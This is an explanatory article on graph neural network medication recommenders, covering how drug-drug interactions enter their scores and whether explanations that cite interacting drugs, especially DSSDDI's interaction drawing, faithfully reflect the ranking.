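# Explaining graph-based drug recommendations to clinicians by the interacting drugs behind them

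## How does a graph-based recommender rank drugs, and where do interactions come in?

A medication recommender is a computer program that proposes medicines for a patient based on the patient's health record. Most published recommenders learn from past hospital prescriptions. They are meant for people with several illnesses, whose treatment is hard to plan because their medicines can interfere with one another. Many use a graph neural network, a model that represents each item in a network as a vector (a list of numbers) and updates that vector with information from linked items. If the items are drugs and the links are known interactions, the recommender could explain a suggested drug by naming the drugs it interacts with, and a doctor could check that reason against what she knows of pharmacology. Whether this works depends on where the interactions enter the calculation, which varies considerably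 between recommenders. Some that are built around drug safety no longer contain any interaction links when they score a drug.

A 74-year-old man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and a tablet for high blood pressure sees his doctor about an attack of gout. She could prescribe ibuprofen, colchicine or prednisolone. Ibuprofen is a common choice, but taking it with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding. This is a drug-drug interaction, meaning that taking one drug changes the effect or safety of another. *Computational approaches for drug–drug interaction prediction* (Hashir, Yar and colleagues, 2026), a review of 238 studies, describes interactions as a major cause of preventable harm in patients on many medicines. Hospital software often checks prescriptions against lists of known interactions, but according to the review, these rule-based checks are hard to keep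 up to date with new drugs and new uses, and they are biased towards the interactions that researchers have studied most. A recommender can take interactions into account earlier, while it ranks the drugs.

### From a record to a ranked list

The recommender starts from an interaction graph, whose nodes are drugs and whose edges are recorded drug-drug interactions. Two drugs joined by an edge are neighbours, whether or not a given patient takes either of them. The graph is stored as a square table $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if drugs $i$ and $j$ have a recorded interaction and 0 if they don't.

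Much of the research uses MIMIC-III, a collection of intensive-care records from a Boston hospital, and TWOSIDES, a database of side effects associated with pairs of drugs. The interaction graph in *SafeDrug* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) has 131 nodes and 448 edges, which link about one in nineteen of the possible pairs. Each node is a class of drugs at the third level of the ATC code, the international system for classifying medicines, so warfarin shares the node B01A with other anti-clotting drugs such as low-dose aspirin. An edge between two classes may not hold for every drug in them, and the same is true of an explanation that cites the edge.

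The recommender also needs a description of the patient. Bian, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Decision Support System for Chronic Diseases Based on Drug-Drug Interactions*, use a patient-drug graph, with patients on one side, drugs on the other, and an edge wherever a patient takes a drug. Recommending then means predicting edges that are not there yet. Other models do without this graph and condense the patient's diagnoses and procedures, visit by visit, into a single vector. Either way there is a vector $p$ for the patient and a vector $z_v$ for each drug $v$. The simplest score is their dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results), which a squashing function $\sigma$ turns into a probability between 0 and 1:

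$$\hat{y}_v = \sigma(p \cdot z_v)$$

Every drug the model scores this way is a candidate drug. The $k$ candidates with the highest scores form the top-k list that the doctor sees, and the drugs on it are the suggested drugs. Many published models apply a cut-off instead. SafeDrug keeps every drug with a probability above 0.5, which came to about twenty drug classes per visit. It is also designed to reproduce a whole prescription, whereas the doctor in the example wants to add one drug to an existing prescription. For the man with gout, a perfect SafeDrug list would include the warfarin he already takes.

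### One layer of message passing

In a graph neural network each drug starts with a vector that training has adjusted. One layer of the network then does the following for all drugs at once. Each drug sends its vector along its edges, and the vector that travels along an edge is called a message. Each drug averages the messages that arrive, adds its own vector, and puts the sum through a small learned function. Bian and colleagues write the step for drug $v$ in a form close to this:

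$$z_v' = f\left((1+\varepsilon)\,z_v + \frac{1}{|N_v|}\sum_{u \in N_v} z_u\right)$$

Here $N_v$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, $|N_v|$ is the size of that set, $\varepsilon$ is a learned number that sets how much weight the drug's own vector keeps, and $f$ is the learned function.

A toy example shows how this affects a score. Suppose the vectors have only two entries, $\varepsilon$ is 0 and $f$ leaves its input unchanged. Ibuprofen starts at (1, 0). Its three neighbours are warfarin at (0, 2), prednisolone at (2, 1), and lithium, a drug for bipolar disorder whose blood level ibuprofen can raise, at (1, 3). Their average is (1, 2), so ibuprofen's new vector is (2, 2). If the man's vector is (1, −1), the dot product is 0 and ibuprofen gets a probability of 0.50. Without the edge to lithium, the average is (1, 1.5), the new vector is (2, 1.5), and the probability is 0.62. The lithium edge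 therefore lowers ibuprofen's probability by 12 percentage points, although the man has never taken lithium. For a different patient, with the vector (0, 1), the same edge raises it from 0.82 to 0.88.

So an edge can raise or lower a score, depending on the values learned in training and on the patient. The known interaction between ibuprofen and lithium, for example, could do either. A second layer repeats the step with the updated vectors, so ibuprofen's vector also includes some information from drugs that interact with lithium but have no recorded interaction with ibuprofen.

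### Interactions as edges at scoring time

Shang, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *GAMENet*, set the pattern for putting the interaction graph inside the recommender. Their model holds two graphs over the same drugs: the interaction graph, and a second one that links drugs which doctors have prescribed together. Two layers of message passing run over each. The model then subtracts one result from the other:

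$$M = Z_{\text{together}} - \beta\, Z_{\text{interact}}$$

Presumably, a drug is meant to rank higher if it is habitually combined with other drugs and lower if it interacts with them. The minus sign does not guarantee this, because training also sets the weights inside $Z_{\text{interact}}$ and can flip their signs.

The table $M$ has one row per drug and serves as a memory. The model compares the patient's vector with every row, mixes the rows in proportion to how well they match, and feeds the mixture and the patient's vector to a final layer that gives a probability for each drug. Because the mixture draws on all the rows, an edge between two drugs can shift the score of a third. An explanation of ibuprofen's rank based only on its own neighbours may therefore miss part of what affected its score. Neighbours affect a drug's score more directly in *ACDNet* (Mi, Zu and colleagues, 2023),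 where part of the score is the similarity between the drug's own vector, which already contains its neighbours' messages, and a summary of the patient's past medicines.

GAMENet and ACDNet both use the table $A$ when they score drugs. An explanation by interacting drugs requires at least this, because it lets a sceptic delete one edge, rerun the trained model for the same patient, and see whether the drug's rank changes.

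It is less clear how much the edges contribute to safety. Shang and colleagues compared GAMENet with a variant that lacked interaction knowledge. The interaction rate, the share of drug pairs on the recommended list that have an edge between them, was 7.5% with the knowledge and 8.5% without it, compared with 7.8% for the doctors' own prescriptions. But GAMENet's training also penalizes interactions, and the paper describes the variant too briefly to show whether the graph or the penalty made the difference. Three years later, Yang and colleagues reran GAMENet on their version of the data and got a rate of 8.6%, above the doctors' 8.1%.

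*GraphDiffMed* (Saxena and Shibata, 2026) still passes messages over the interaction graph to refine the drug vectors. It also uses interactions to adjust the model's attention, the weights that decide how much each past visit counts. For each pair of visits, the model calculates the share of drug pairs across them that interact and adds a tenth of that share to the raw attention value. The adjustment is one number per pair of visits, so, as Saxena and Shibata point out, it cannot vary between individual drug pairs. In principle, a drug's rank could be traced through this adjustment to an earlier visit with many interacting drugs, but not to a particular drug such as warfarin.

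### Interactions as a training penalty

The prescriptions that recommenders learn from are not free of interactions. In MIMIC-III about 8% of the drug pairs that doctors prescribed together have an edge in the graph, and a model that copied the doctors perfectly would copy those pairs too. The usual remedy is an extra term in the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L_{\text{DDI}} = \sum_i \sum_j A_{ij}\,\hat{y}_i\,\hat{y}_j$$

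The term sums over every pair of drugs, adding the product of their predicted probabilities if they interact and nothing if they do not ($A_{ij} = 0$). With warfarin at 0.9 and ibuprofen at 0.6, the penalty is 0.54 (counted twice, since the sum runs over both orders). Lowering ibuprofen to 0.2 reduces it to 0.18. The downward pressure on ibuprofen is proportional to the summed probabilities of the drugs it interacts with, so for this patient warfarin at 0.9 matters a lot and lithium at 0.01 hardly at all. This describes the clinical problem rather better than message passing, in which every neighbour has an influence for every patient.

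SafeDrug uses its interaction table through this penalty. Its designers set a target interaction rate. While the recommended lists stay below the target, training optimizes only for accuracy; above it, training gradually shifts toward reducing the penalty. With the target at 6%, SafeDrug's lists had an interaction rate of 5.9%. With the target at zero, the rate fell to 0.7%, but the average list shrank from twenty drugs to fourteen, and the overlap with what doctors had prescribed (the drugs common to both lists as a share of all drugs on either) dropped from 0.52 to 0.42. The target is set in advance and affects every patient's list, but an explanation based on individual drugs would not reveal it.

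SafeDrug does not use the table $A$ after training. It does contain a graph neural network, but the network's messages pass between the atoms of a molecule, so tracing them back from a score leads to atoms and chemical bonds, never to another drug. Deleting the edge between warfarin and ibuprofen from the table therefore leaves every score of the trained model unchanged. To find out what the edge did, one would have to retrain the whole model without it, and the effect of one edge among 448 might well be indistinguishable from the ordinary variation between training runs.

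The penalty is also where some of the strongest recent results come from. Li, Pan and Qi (2026), in *Clinical Evidence-Guided Residual Learning for Medication Recommendation with Dynamic DDI Regularization*, present a model called EviDrug, which beat twelve earlier ones, GAMENet and SafeDrug included, on three measures of agreement with real prescriptions in three sets of hospital data. Their penalty targets the rate of interactions instead of the sum:

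$$R = \frac{\sum_{i<j} A_{ij}\,q_i\,q_j}{\sum_{i<j} q_i\,q_j}$$

where $q_i$ is a number between 0 and 1 that says how close drug $i$ is to making the list. After each round of training the program measures the rate on actual lists and strengthens the penalty if the rate is above its target, or relaxes it if the rate is below. To isolate the effect, Li and colleagues trained the same starting model for equally long with and without the penalty. On MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, the interaction rate was 5.2% with it and 5.7% without, and accuracy was practically the same.

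Li and colleagues also derive how this penalty affects individual scores. It lowers a drug's score if its share of interacting partners is above the average for the lists, and raises the score if the share is below. Colchicine might therefore gain a few points because it has few interactions, and there would be no interacting drug to name as the reason. At scoring time, the penalty adds "zero inference parameters or forward passes", which helps speed but leaves none of the penalty's edges to use in an explanation.

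### Interactions as a filter on the finished list

In the simplest method, the model ranks the candidates without using interactions, and a separate rule then removes any drug that interacts with something the patient takes. If ibuprofen ranked first and colchicine second for a patient on warfarin, the rule would remove ibuprofen and colchicine would move up. The edge between ibuprofen and warfarin is the exact reason for the removal, and it helps explain colchicine's new rank. But interactions play no part in the scores, so the edge can't explain why ibuprofen scored highest or why colchicine scored above prednisolone.

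Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HEM-Med*, offer a more flexible relative of the filter, tested on records from 149 American hospitals. Interactions play no part in training their model. A pool of sixty candidates goes into a last step, which searches for the set of drugs with the best total. Each drug adds the logarithm of its probability, and each interacting pair in the set costs

$$\lambda \cdot \text{severity} \cdot (1 - \rho)$$

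where $\rho$ reflects how often doctors give the two drugs together in practice, so that a pair in routine use costs less. (Further terms reward a suitable number of drugs and discourage duplicates from the same therapeutic category.) Suppose ibuprofen has a probability of 0.6 and colchicine 0.5. Replacing ibuprofen with colchicine loses log 0.6 − log 0.5, about 0.18. If warfarin is in the set and nothing else changes, the swap pays as soon as the warfarin–ibuprofen pair costs more than 0.18. A doctor could follow that sum with a pencil.

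HEM-Med includes a small deduction for interactions in the score that admits a drug to the pool of sixty, so it is not a pure filter. Xiao and colleagues write the deduction as a property of the candidate alone, with no partner drug in the formula. So even in HEM-Med, specific pairs of drugs appear only in the final selection.

Of the designs described so far, only those that use interaction edges to calculate scores make it possible to trace a drug's score to a neighbouring drug. A training penalty changes the model's weights, from which individual interactions can't be recovered, while a filter uses interactions to remove drugs from the list. Some models, such as GAMENet and GraphDiffMed, combine these methods, so tracing their edges shows only the part of the interactions' influence that passes through those edges.

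### Three meanings of "interacting drug"

A doctor who reads that a suggestion depends on an interacting drug will probably think of a medicine the patient already takes. For the man with gout, that is warfarin, and this sense of "interacting drug" matters most for his safety. A model can take his warfarin into account only if his current medicines are among its inputs. SafeDrug's inputs are only diagnoses and procedures, so it cannot rank ibuprofen low because he takes warfarin. At most, it ranks ibuprofen low because his diagnoses resemble those of patients for whom warfarin was likely, and it learned in training to keep ibuprofen off such patients' lists. GAMENet and ACDNet do use earlier prescriptions. *Knowledge-Induced Medicine Prescribing Network for Medication Recommendation* (Mulyadi and Suk, 2023) goes further and builds a separate graph for each hospital admission from the medicines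 on the patient's own record, with edges between those that interact. But a drug new to the patient is not in those past graphs, so none of their edges lead to it.

The phrase can also mean another drug on the same list. The training penalty, the interaction rate and the final step of HEM-Med all use this sense, since they count pairs among the recommended drugs. *Conditional Generation Net for Medication Recommendation* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) also uses it, in a model that fills its list one drug at a time and takes the drugs already placed into account when it picks the next. In the example, prednisolone is such a drug, because taking it with ibuprofen raises the risk of stomach ulcers. This matters if the doctor means to prescribe everything on the list. But if she treats the list as a set of alternatives for one attack of gout, the patient would never take ibuprofen and prednisolone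 together, and a penalty on the pair has lowered the ranking of a good option for no clinical reason.

Finally, some of a candidate drug's neighbours in the graph are drugs the patient has never taken, like lithium in the toy calculation. Wu and colleagues use the same interaction graph for all patients, as does GAMENet, so every neighbour sends its message every time. In the data of Yang and colleagues, the average visit involves about 11 of the 131 drug classes. If edges were spread evenly, roughly nine in ten of a candidate's neighbours would be drugs the patient is not on. Widely used drugs may well have more recorded interactions, which would lower the figure, but the graph would have to be very uneven for the patient's own medicines to be the majority. A list of the neighbours that shaped a score will therefore often consist largely of drugs that are irrelevant to the patient.

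### Post hoc, faithful and plausible

A post hoc explanation is computed after training, for a model that was not built to give one. In the system of Bian and colleagues, for example, the scoring network first selects the drugs, and then a separate search extracts part of the interaction graph around them to show the doctor. This procedure does not ensure that the edges shown influenced the selection.

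An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the output. In the toy case, "the edge to lithium lowered ibuprofen from 0.62 to 0.50" is faithful, but it would confuse the doctor, whose patient has no connection to lithium.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a human expert, whether or not it is faithful to the model. "Ibuprofen ranks low because this patient takes warfarin" is highly plausible, but it would be a false account of a SafeDrug score. Pictures can mislead in the same way. In one step of EviDrug, every candidate drug exchanges information with every other, and one could easily draw the attention weights as a map of drug pairs. That step uses no interaction data, but a pharmacologist who saw a thick line between warfarin and ibuprofen would take it to represent their known interaction. Hashir and colleagues complain that explanations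 in this field are often just such attention heatmaps, with little connection to how clinicians think. A heatmap that matched clinicians' thinking would be more persuasive but could still misrepresent the model.

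## What does a system that cites interacting drugs show the doctor?

DSSDDI, the recommender that Bian and colleagues built for older patients in Hong Kong, shows the doctor a list of suggested drugs beside a drawing of their interactions. Each dot in the drawing is a drug. A blue line marks a synergy, meaning that two drugs have a greater effect together than their separate effects would suggest. A red line marks an antagonism, a term Bian and colleagues use mostly for pairs that can do harm together. In the paper's sketch, the system suggests drugs D1 and D2. The text under the drawing lists a synergy between them and four antagonisms linking them to D3 and D5, which are not on the list of suggestions. A doctor would probably conclude that the system chose D1 and D2 because they work well together and left out D3 and D5 because they clash with the suggested drugs. Bian and colleagues also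 present the drawing as an explanation of "why we suggest these drugs".

Interactions do affect the scores in DSSDDI. But the drawing comes from a separate program that never looks at the scores.

### Patients, drugs and interactions

The data are 4,157 interview records of people aged 65 and over, many with high blood pressure, heart disease or diabetes. Each record has 71 features, including age, blood pressure, past illnesses and answers to questions about mood. The system uses these features to predict which of 86 drugs a person takes, and Bian and colleagues test it on patients they left out of the training.

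The questionnaire covers past use of some drug families, such as alpha-blockers, but not of specific drugs. If the man with gout filled it in, DSSDDI would have no record that he takes warfarin.

The interactions come from DrugCombDB, a public database of drug combinations. It classes 97 pairs of the 86 drugs as synergistic and 243 as antagonistic, together about 9% of all possible pairs. Bian and colleagues label the synergistic pairs 1 and the antagonistic pairs −1. They also add a random sample of pairs with no recorded interaction, labelled 0.

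### How an interaction reaches a score

Each drug gets a vector $z_v$ from a graph neural network that runs over these interactions. Training adjusts the network until the dot product of two drugs' vectors comes close to the label of the pair:

$$L = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(v,u)\in E}\left(z_v \cdot z_u - e_{vu}\right)^2$$

Here $e_{vu}$ is the label (1, −1 or 0) and $E$ is the set of labelled pairs used for training. The vectors of synergistic drugs therefore end up pointing in similar directions, and those of antagonistic drugs in roughly opposite directions.

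The simplest version of the network uses the averaging step described earlier, which mixes messages from synergistic and antagonistic neighbours without distinguishing between them. The version with the best results keeps two vectors per drug, one for synergy and one for antagonism. A drug's synergy vector takes in the synergy vectors of its synergistic neighbours and the antagonism vectors of its antagonistic neighbours. In effect, the network treats two drugs as synergistic if both are antagonistic to a third. Pharmacology has no such rule. For example, warfarin and lithium both interact badly with ibuprofen, but that doesn't mean they go well together.

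The score of drug $v$ for patient $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_{iv} = f\left([\,h_i \odot (h'_v + z_v),\; T_{iv}\,]\right)$$

The vector $h_i$ comes from the patient's 71 features. The drug's other vector, $h'_v$, comes from a general biomedical database and from the records of who takes the drug. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry. $T_{iv}$ is either 0 or 1, and $f$ is a small learned network.

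The interaction vector $z_v$ is the same for every patient, but its effect on the score depends on $h_i$. Suppose that $f$ adds up the entries, and that the interaction vectors are (1, 0) for warfarin and (−1, 0) for ibuprofen, so their dot product is −1. For a patient with the vector (0.8, 0.3), the interaction vectors add 0.8 to warfarin's score and subtract 0.8 from ibuprofen's. For a patient with (−0.8, 0.3), they do the reverse. An antagonism thus tends to favour whichever drug of the pair better fits the patient's features, regardless of whether the patient takes either drug.

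The number $T_{iv}$, which Bian and colleagues call the treatment, carries interactions into the score in a different way. They set it in three steps:

1. It is 1 for every drug that a patient in the data takes, and 0 otherwise.
2. A clustering program sorts the patients into groups with similar features. If one member of a group takes a drug, the number becomes 1 for the whole group.
3. If the number is 1 for a drug, it also becomes 1 for every drug synergistic with it.

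If anyone in a patient's group takes indapamide, a diuretic for high blood pressure, then $T$ is 1 for perindopril, another blood-pressure drug, because the database records a synergy between the two. $T$ does not depend on antagonisms. It is also a coarse signal, because a typical group is probably large enough that someone in it takes almost any common drug. The number of groups follows the number of chronic diseases in the data, ten to fifteen according to the paper's charts, so an average group would contain well over a hundred training records.

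Bian and colleagues use $T$ to train the model on "counterfactual links". For each patient and drug, the program looks for a similar patient and a similar drug with the opposite value of $T$. It then uses whether the second patient takes the second drug to estimate what would have happened with the first pair if $T$ had been different. This is meant to capture the causal effect of interactions on prescribing, but $T$ depends largely on what similar patients take, so it can change without any interaction being involved. The links are used only for training and do not appear in the drawing.

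### How the system makes the drawing

Once DSSDDI has its top-k list, a search program looks for a densely connected part of the interaction graph that contains all the suggested drugs. It measures density by triangles, which are sets of three drugs that all interact with one another. The program first joins the suggested drugs by a tree of edges, preferring edges in dense regions. It then adds adjoining edges that are at least as well embedded in triangles as the tree's weakest edge, until the subgraph reaches a preset size. It keeps the densest connected part of this subgraph that still contains every suggested drug. Finally, it repeatedly removes the drugs furthest from the suggested ones and returns the most compact version found.

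The number of triangles around an edge has no clinical meaning. If ibuprofen's edge to warfarin lay in no triangle, the search could leave warfarin out, even though that interaction matters most to the man with gout. A search that trims for density and compactness can't guarantee that the drawing contains "all drug-drug interactions associated with the suggested drugs", which is how Bian and colleagues define its contents. A doctor should not take a missing line to mean that two drugs are safe together.

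The drawing comes with a number called Suggestion Satisfaction, which is supposed to measure how reasonable the list is:

$$SS = \alpha\,\frac{2(s+1)}{(a+1)\,(k(k-1)+2)} + (1-\alpha)\,\frac{b}{k(n-k)}$$

Here $k$ is the number of suggested drugs and $n$ the number of drugs in the drawing. The suggested drugs have $s$ synergies and $a$ antagonisms among themselves, and $b$ antagonisms with the other drugs in the drawing. The weight $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1.

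With two suggested drugs, the first fraction is 1.0 if they are synergistic, 0.5 if they do not interact and 0.25 if they are antagonistic. The second fraction is the share of possible pairs between suggested and other drugs that are antagonistic. In the sketch with D1 and D2, the suggested drugs are synergistic and all four of these pairs are antagonistic, so both fractions and the total are 1.

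The second fraction raises a list's score when its drugs have antagonisms with drugs that are not on it, on the reasoning that the system has avoided those combinations. Many lists will gain some of this score automatically, because the search picks the other drugs for their connections and 71% of the connections in the graph are antagonisms. Adding a drug with many harmful interactions can even improve the score. If the patient already takes one of the drugs off the list, the same red line would be a warning.

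Bian and colleagues use Suggestion Satisfaction to compare how explainable different recommenders are. For lists of six drugs, DSSDDI scores 0.108 and the best earlier method 0.087, an improvement of 25%. The paper gives no value for $\alpha$, but one of the weaker methods averages exactly 0.5000 for two drugs and 0.2500 for three. The first fraction has these values when a list contains no interactions, which suggests that $\alpha$ was close to 1. In that case, an interaction-free list of six would score 0.0625, and a single synergy would add another 0.0625, so DSSDDI's lead would amount to about a third of one synergy per list. DSSDDI was also trained on the interaction graph used to calculate the measure, so its higher score is unsurprising. The formula includes neither the patient nor the model's calculations, so it can't measure whether the drawing explains the ranking.

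### The same list always gets the same explanation

The search program takes two inputs, the interaction graph and the set of suggested drugs. Suppose two recommenders both suggest ibuprofen, colchicine and prednisolone for the man with gout. One learned from interactions, while the other has no interaction data and copies what similar patients take. The program returns the same drawing for both, because it has no information about how either list was produced. Even if the drawing happened to give the true reason for the first list, it would give a false reason for the second.

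The program also ignores the order of the list. The drawing would stay the same if ibuprofen and prednisolone swapped places, so it can't explain why one drug ranks above another.

Unlike the copying model, DSSDDI learned its vectors from this graph, so some of the lines in the drawing probably influenced the scores. But other interactions, which the search left out, may have had more influence, and some of the lines may have had almost none. The drawing doesn't show which lines influenced the scores and which didn't.

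For one patient with cardiovascular disease, Bian and colleagues draw the interactions around the drugs suggested by DSSDDI and by four other methods that don't use interaction data. One of these four, a chain of simple statistical classifiers, suggests gabapentin, a drug for epilepsy, together with doxazosin, a drug for high blood pressure. The search draws a red line between the two drugs. That interaction may be a good reason to distrust the suggestion, but the classifiers didn't use it to make the suggestion.

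For the same patient, DSSDDI suggests simvastatin and atorvastatin, which lower cholesterol, and isosorbide, which widens blood vessels. The paper says DSSDDI does not suggest gabapentin because it is antagonistic to isosorbide. A simpler possible explanation is that a patient with heart disease and no epilepsy has little use for gabapentin, and the drawing would look the same in either case.

### How much of the ranking depends on interactions?

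Bian and colleagues also trained DSSDDI without the interaction vectors $z_v$. Recall@6, the share of the drugs patients actually take that appear among the first six suggestions, fell from 0.852 to 0.797. The reduced model still did better than LightGCN (0.735), a general-purpose graph recommender that learns only from which patients take which drugs. So the interaction vectors help, but most of the accuracy seems to come from other information, such as the patient's features and prescribers' habits.

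Some of the gain may not be due to interactions in particular. When Bian and colleagues replaced the interaction vectors with ready-made ones from the general biomedical database, Recall@6 was 0.817, which recovers about a third of the loss. The type of network also matters. With one of the four types they tried, the full system scored 0.785, slightly worse than with no interaction vectors. The paper reports a single figure for each version, so it is hard to tell how much of these differences is due to chance.

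The comparison also leaves the total contribution of interactions to accuracy unknown. The reduced model omits $z_v$, but by the paper's description it keeps $T$ and therefore the synergies used to build $T$, so the comparison shows only what the vectors contribute. More importantly, an average over all patients can't show that a given interaction affected the recommendation of a given drug.

### Four changes of rank

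For that, Bian and colleagues offer four cases, in which they compare DSSDDI's ranking with that of a model without interactions.

| Patient | Drug | Rank without interactions | Rank in DSSDDI | Interaction given as the reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2417 | perindopril | 5 | 4 | synergy with indapamide |
| 2341 | theophylline | 3 | 10 | antagonism with enalapril |
| 2341 | enalapril | 4 | 6 | antagonism with theophylline |
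| 3117 | felodipine | 8 | 4 | antagonists in common with amlodipine |
| 6 | metformin | 2 | 6 | antagonism with isosorbide |

According to the text, the model without interactions is LightGCN. If so, it differs from DSSDDI in much more than interactions. DSSDDI also represents patients differently, and elsewhere in the paper Bian and colleagues credit this with much of its advantage over LightGCN. Any of the changes in the table could come from that difference.

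A proper test would be to delete one edge from DSSDDI's graph, keep everything else the same, and see whether the drug's rank changes for the same patient. Each edge is also a training label, so the test would require retraining the model without it, preferably several times.

Patient 2417 takes both perindopril and indapamide, and the synergy between them is clinically sensible. *Duplicate prescriptions* (Heck, Krichevsky and colleagues, 2021) gives a scheme for judging overlapping prescriptions, which classes a drug of perindopril's type plus a thiazide diuretic, a close relative of indapamide, as an established combination. But perindopril's rise from fifth to fourth place is the smallest possible, and it could also have happened because the drug in fourth place fell. Deleting the edge between perindopril and indapamide would test this. If perindopril stays fourth, the synergy did not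 cause the rise.

Enalapril lowers blood pressure and theophylline treats asthma. The paper attributes the fall of both drugs to the antagonism between them. This is a little odd, because training pushes the vectors of antagonistic drugs in opposite directions, which raised one score and lowered the other in the simple example above. Both can still fall, because real vectors have 64 entries and the final network is not a simple sum. But it is at least as likely that theophylline matched this patient poorly in DSSDDI for some other reason. Deleting the one edge between the drugs would settle the question, because both should rise again if the antagonism was responsible.

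Felodipine and amlodipine, two blood-pressure drugs of the same class, have no recorded interaction, but they share four antagonists: phenytoin, doxazosin, terazosin and prazosin. Bian and colleagues argue that this gives them similar vectors, so felodipine rises along with amlodipine, which moves from fifth place to second. Of the four accounts, this one fits the mathematics best, since two vectors that must both have a dot product of −1 with the same four vectors will tend to be similar. However, the two drugs would also resemble each other in the general biomedical data, because they do the same job. To test the explanation, one would delete felodipine's edges to the four antagonists one at a time. If no single deletion mattered, the remaining three edges might be making up for the missing one, and one would have to delete all four together.

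The drawing is also least suited to explaining this case. A doctor who saw red lines linking felodipine to four other drugs would be unlikely to guess that those links had moved it up the list.

Patient 6 takes metformin, a standard diabetes drug, together with isosorbide. DSSDDI keeps isosorbide in first place but moves metformin down to sixth. This is a mistake judged by what the patient takes, but Bian and colleagues consider the lower rank more reasonable because the pair may cause dizziness and inflammation of the gallbladder. To check that the antagonism lowered metformin's rank, one could delete the edge between the two drugs. Even if metformin then returned to second place, it would still be doubtful whether the demotion was good advice, because the label −1 does not indicate how serious the interaction is or which of the two drugs should be ranked lower.

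### What the labels measure

*DrugCombDB* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes a database designed for finding drug combinations against cancer. Most of its data comes from automated laboratory experiments, which cover 448,555 combinations and 124 human cancer cell lines. In these experiments, two drugs are synergistic if together they kill or inhibit more cancer cells than expected, and antagonistic if they inhibit fewer.

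There are several ways to calculate what to expect. One of them assumes that the drugs act independently. If the first drug inhibits 40% of the cells and the second 50%, the expected figure for both is

$$0.4 + 0.5 - 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.7$$

A result of 80% then points to synergy and 60% to antagonism. Liu and colleagues calculate four such scores and label a combination synergistic or antagonistic only if all four clearly indicate the same effect. They warn that the scores vary with the doses used in the experiment.

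For a patient with a chronic disease, such a label means very little. The experiment uses cells in a dish, so it can't detect the bleeding risk of taking ibuprofen with warfarin, or whether one drug slows the removal of another by the liver or kidneys.

DrugCombDB also includes combinations from other databases, for which "synergistic" and "antagonistic" have different meanings. The combinations labelled antagonistic include 13,397 pairs with clinically reported adverse effects from DrugBank, a reference database on drugs. These pairs make up 85% of the 15,834 combinations from sources other than the experiments, according to a count in *A directed weighted network-based method for drug combinations identification*. The combinations labelled synergistic include approved combinations, pairs of antifungal drugs and combinations from clinical trials. Many of these come from *DCDB 2.0*, an older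 database compiled from a register of clinical trials, a list of drugs approved in the United States and the medical literature. Liu and colleagues note that its 1,363 combinations include 237 unsuccessful uses.

Bian and colleagues do not say which source each of their 340 labels came from. For common drugs such as isosorbide and metformin, the adverse effects they mention suggest that the red lines come mainly from DrugBank. If so, those lines are clinically relevant, but "antagonism" is a misleading name for them. Amlodipine and doxazosin, for example, both lower blood pressure, and the usual worry about taking them together is that it will drop too far. A doctor who read the red line literally would expect each drug to counteract the other. A blue line is even harder to interpret, since it could mean that the two drugs are an approved treatment or that they killed cancer cells.

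DSSDDI records each interaction only as a plus or a minus, while databases made for clinical use include more detail. According to *An Interactive Platform for Unified Assessment of Drug-Drug Interactions* (2025), DrugBank gives accounts of interactions from the literature with severity classes, and commercial systems such as Lexicomp and Micromedex add guidance on what to do. But these systems err on the side of caution and produce so many false alarms that doctors may stop paying attention.

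### Two statins in blue

The clearest example of what can go wrong is the paper's featured case, a patient with cardiovascular disease. DSSDDI suggests simvastatin and atorvastatin for this patient, and a blue line joins the two drugs. Bian and colleagues comment that using both is beneficial for lowering blood fats.

Both drugs are statins, which block the same enzyme, and a doctor would normally prescribe only one of them. Heck and colleagues classify two drugs that act on the same molecular target as a potentially inappropriate duplicate. Their example of an appropriate pair for high cholesterol is a statin with ezetimibe, which works differently.

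The advice for patients of this age is similar. *STOPP/START criteria for potentially inappropriate prescribing in older people* (O'Mahony, Cherubini and colleagues, 2023) reports criteria for reviewing older people's medicines that eleven specialists from eight European countries agreed on. The full list, in *STOPP-START v.3* (O'Mahony, 2023), flags "any duplicate drug class prescription for daily regular use" in people aged 65 and over. Statins are not among its examples, but the rule covers every class. A flag is a reason to review the prescription rather than a ban on it, and in one large trial of an earlier version, clinicians judged that over half of the recommendations software generated from the criteria were not relevant to the patient concerned.

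In this case, the official American prescribing information gives further reasons for concern. Statins can damage muscle, and NDCList's *FDA Label for Simvastatin* lists being 65 or older and taking other lipid-lowering drugs among the risk factors. It adds that Chinese patients may be at higher risk. The patients in the Hong Kong study are all 65 or older, and most are presumably Chinese. The label recommends prescribing an alternative treatment if 40 mg of simvastatin does not lower cholesterol enough, according to the text republished in PrescriberPoint's *Get your patient on Simvastatin*.

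The two statins still raise the list's Suggestion Satisfaction score. For three suggested drugs, the first fraction in the score is 0.25 with no interactions and 0.5 with one synergy, so pairing the statins doubles it.

In two of the four ranking cases, DSSDDI's list includes two drugs of the same class. Patient 3117 takes only felodipine, but DSSDDI ranks amlodipine second and felodipine fourth. Heck and colleagues give amlodipine with another drug of this class as an example of an inappropriate duplicate. Patient 2341 takes perindopril, which DSSDDI ranks third, with enalapril sixth. Both are ACE inhibitors, and O'Mahony's list includes taking two ACE inhibitors as a duplication to avoid. The lists are hard to defend as sets of alternatives, because the DSSDDI paper describes them as combinations and a synergy between alternatives would be irrelevant.

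Doctors and pharmacists should quickly recognize two statins as a duplicate. With less familiar drugs, a blue line could lead them to accept a duplicate they would otherwise have questioned.

### What the drawing is still good for

The drawing can accurately show what a database contains. It could help a doctor who is considering several drugs from the list see which of them have recorded interactions with one another. She could also use the red lines to other drugs to see what not to add later. For these uses, the heading would have to say something like "recorded interactions among these drugs", and each line would need its source.

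The search would also be more useful if it included the patient's current medicines, which is possible because the method already accepts any set of drugs. If warfarin were added to the three suggestions for the man with gout, the drawing could show the edge between warfarin and ibuprofen, if the graph contained it. The drawing still wouldn't explain the ranking, but it would show the danger he faces. However, an ordinary interaction checker already shows such interactions, usually with their severity.

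*ExDDI* (2024), a later paper, generates plain-language explanations of predicted interactions. It draws on DDInter, a database that describes each interaction's consequences and mechanism. A doctor would learn far more from such descriptions than from a red line. But the descriptions only explain why two drugs interact. A recommender would still have to show that the interaction affected its ranking.

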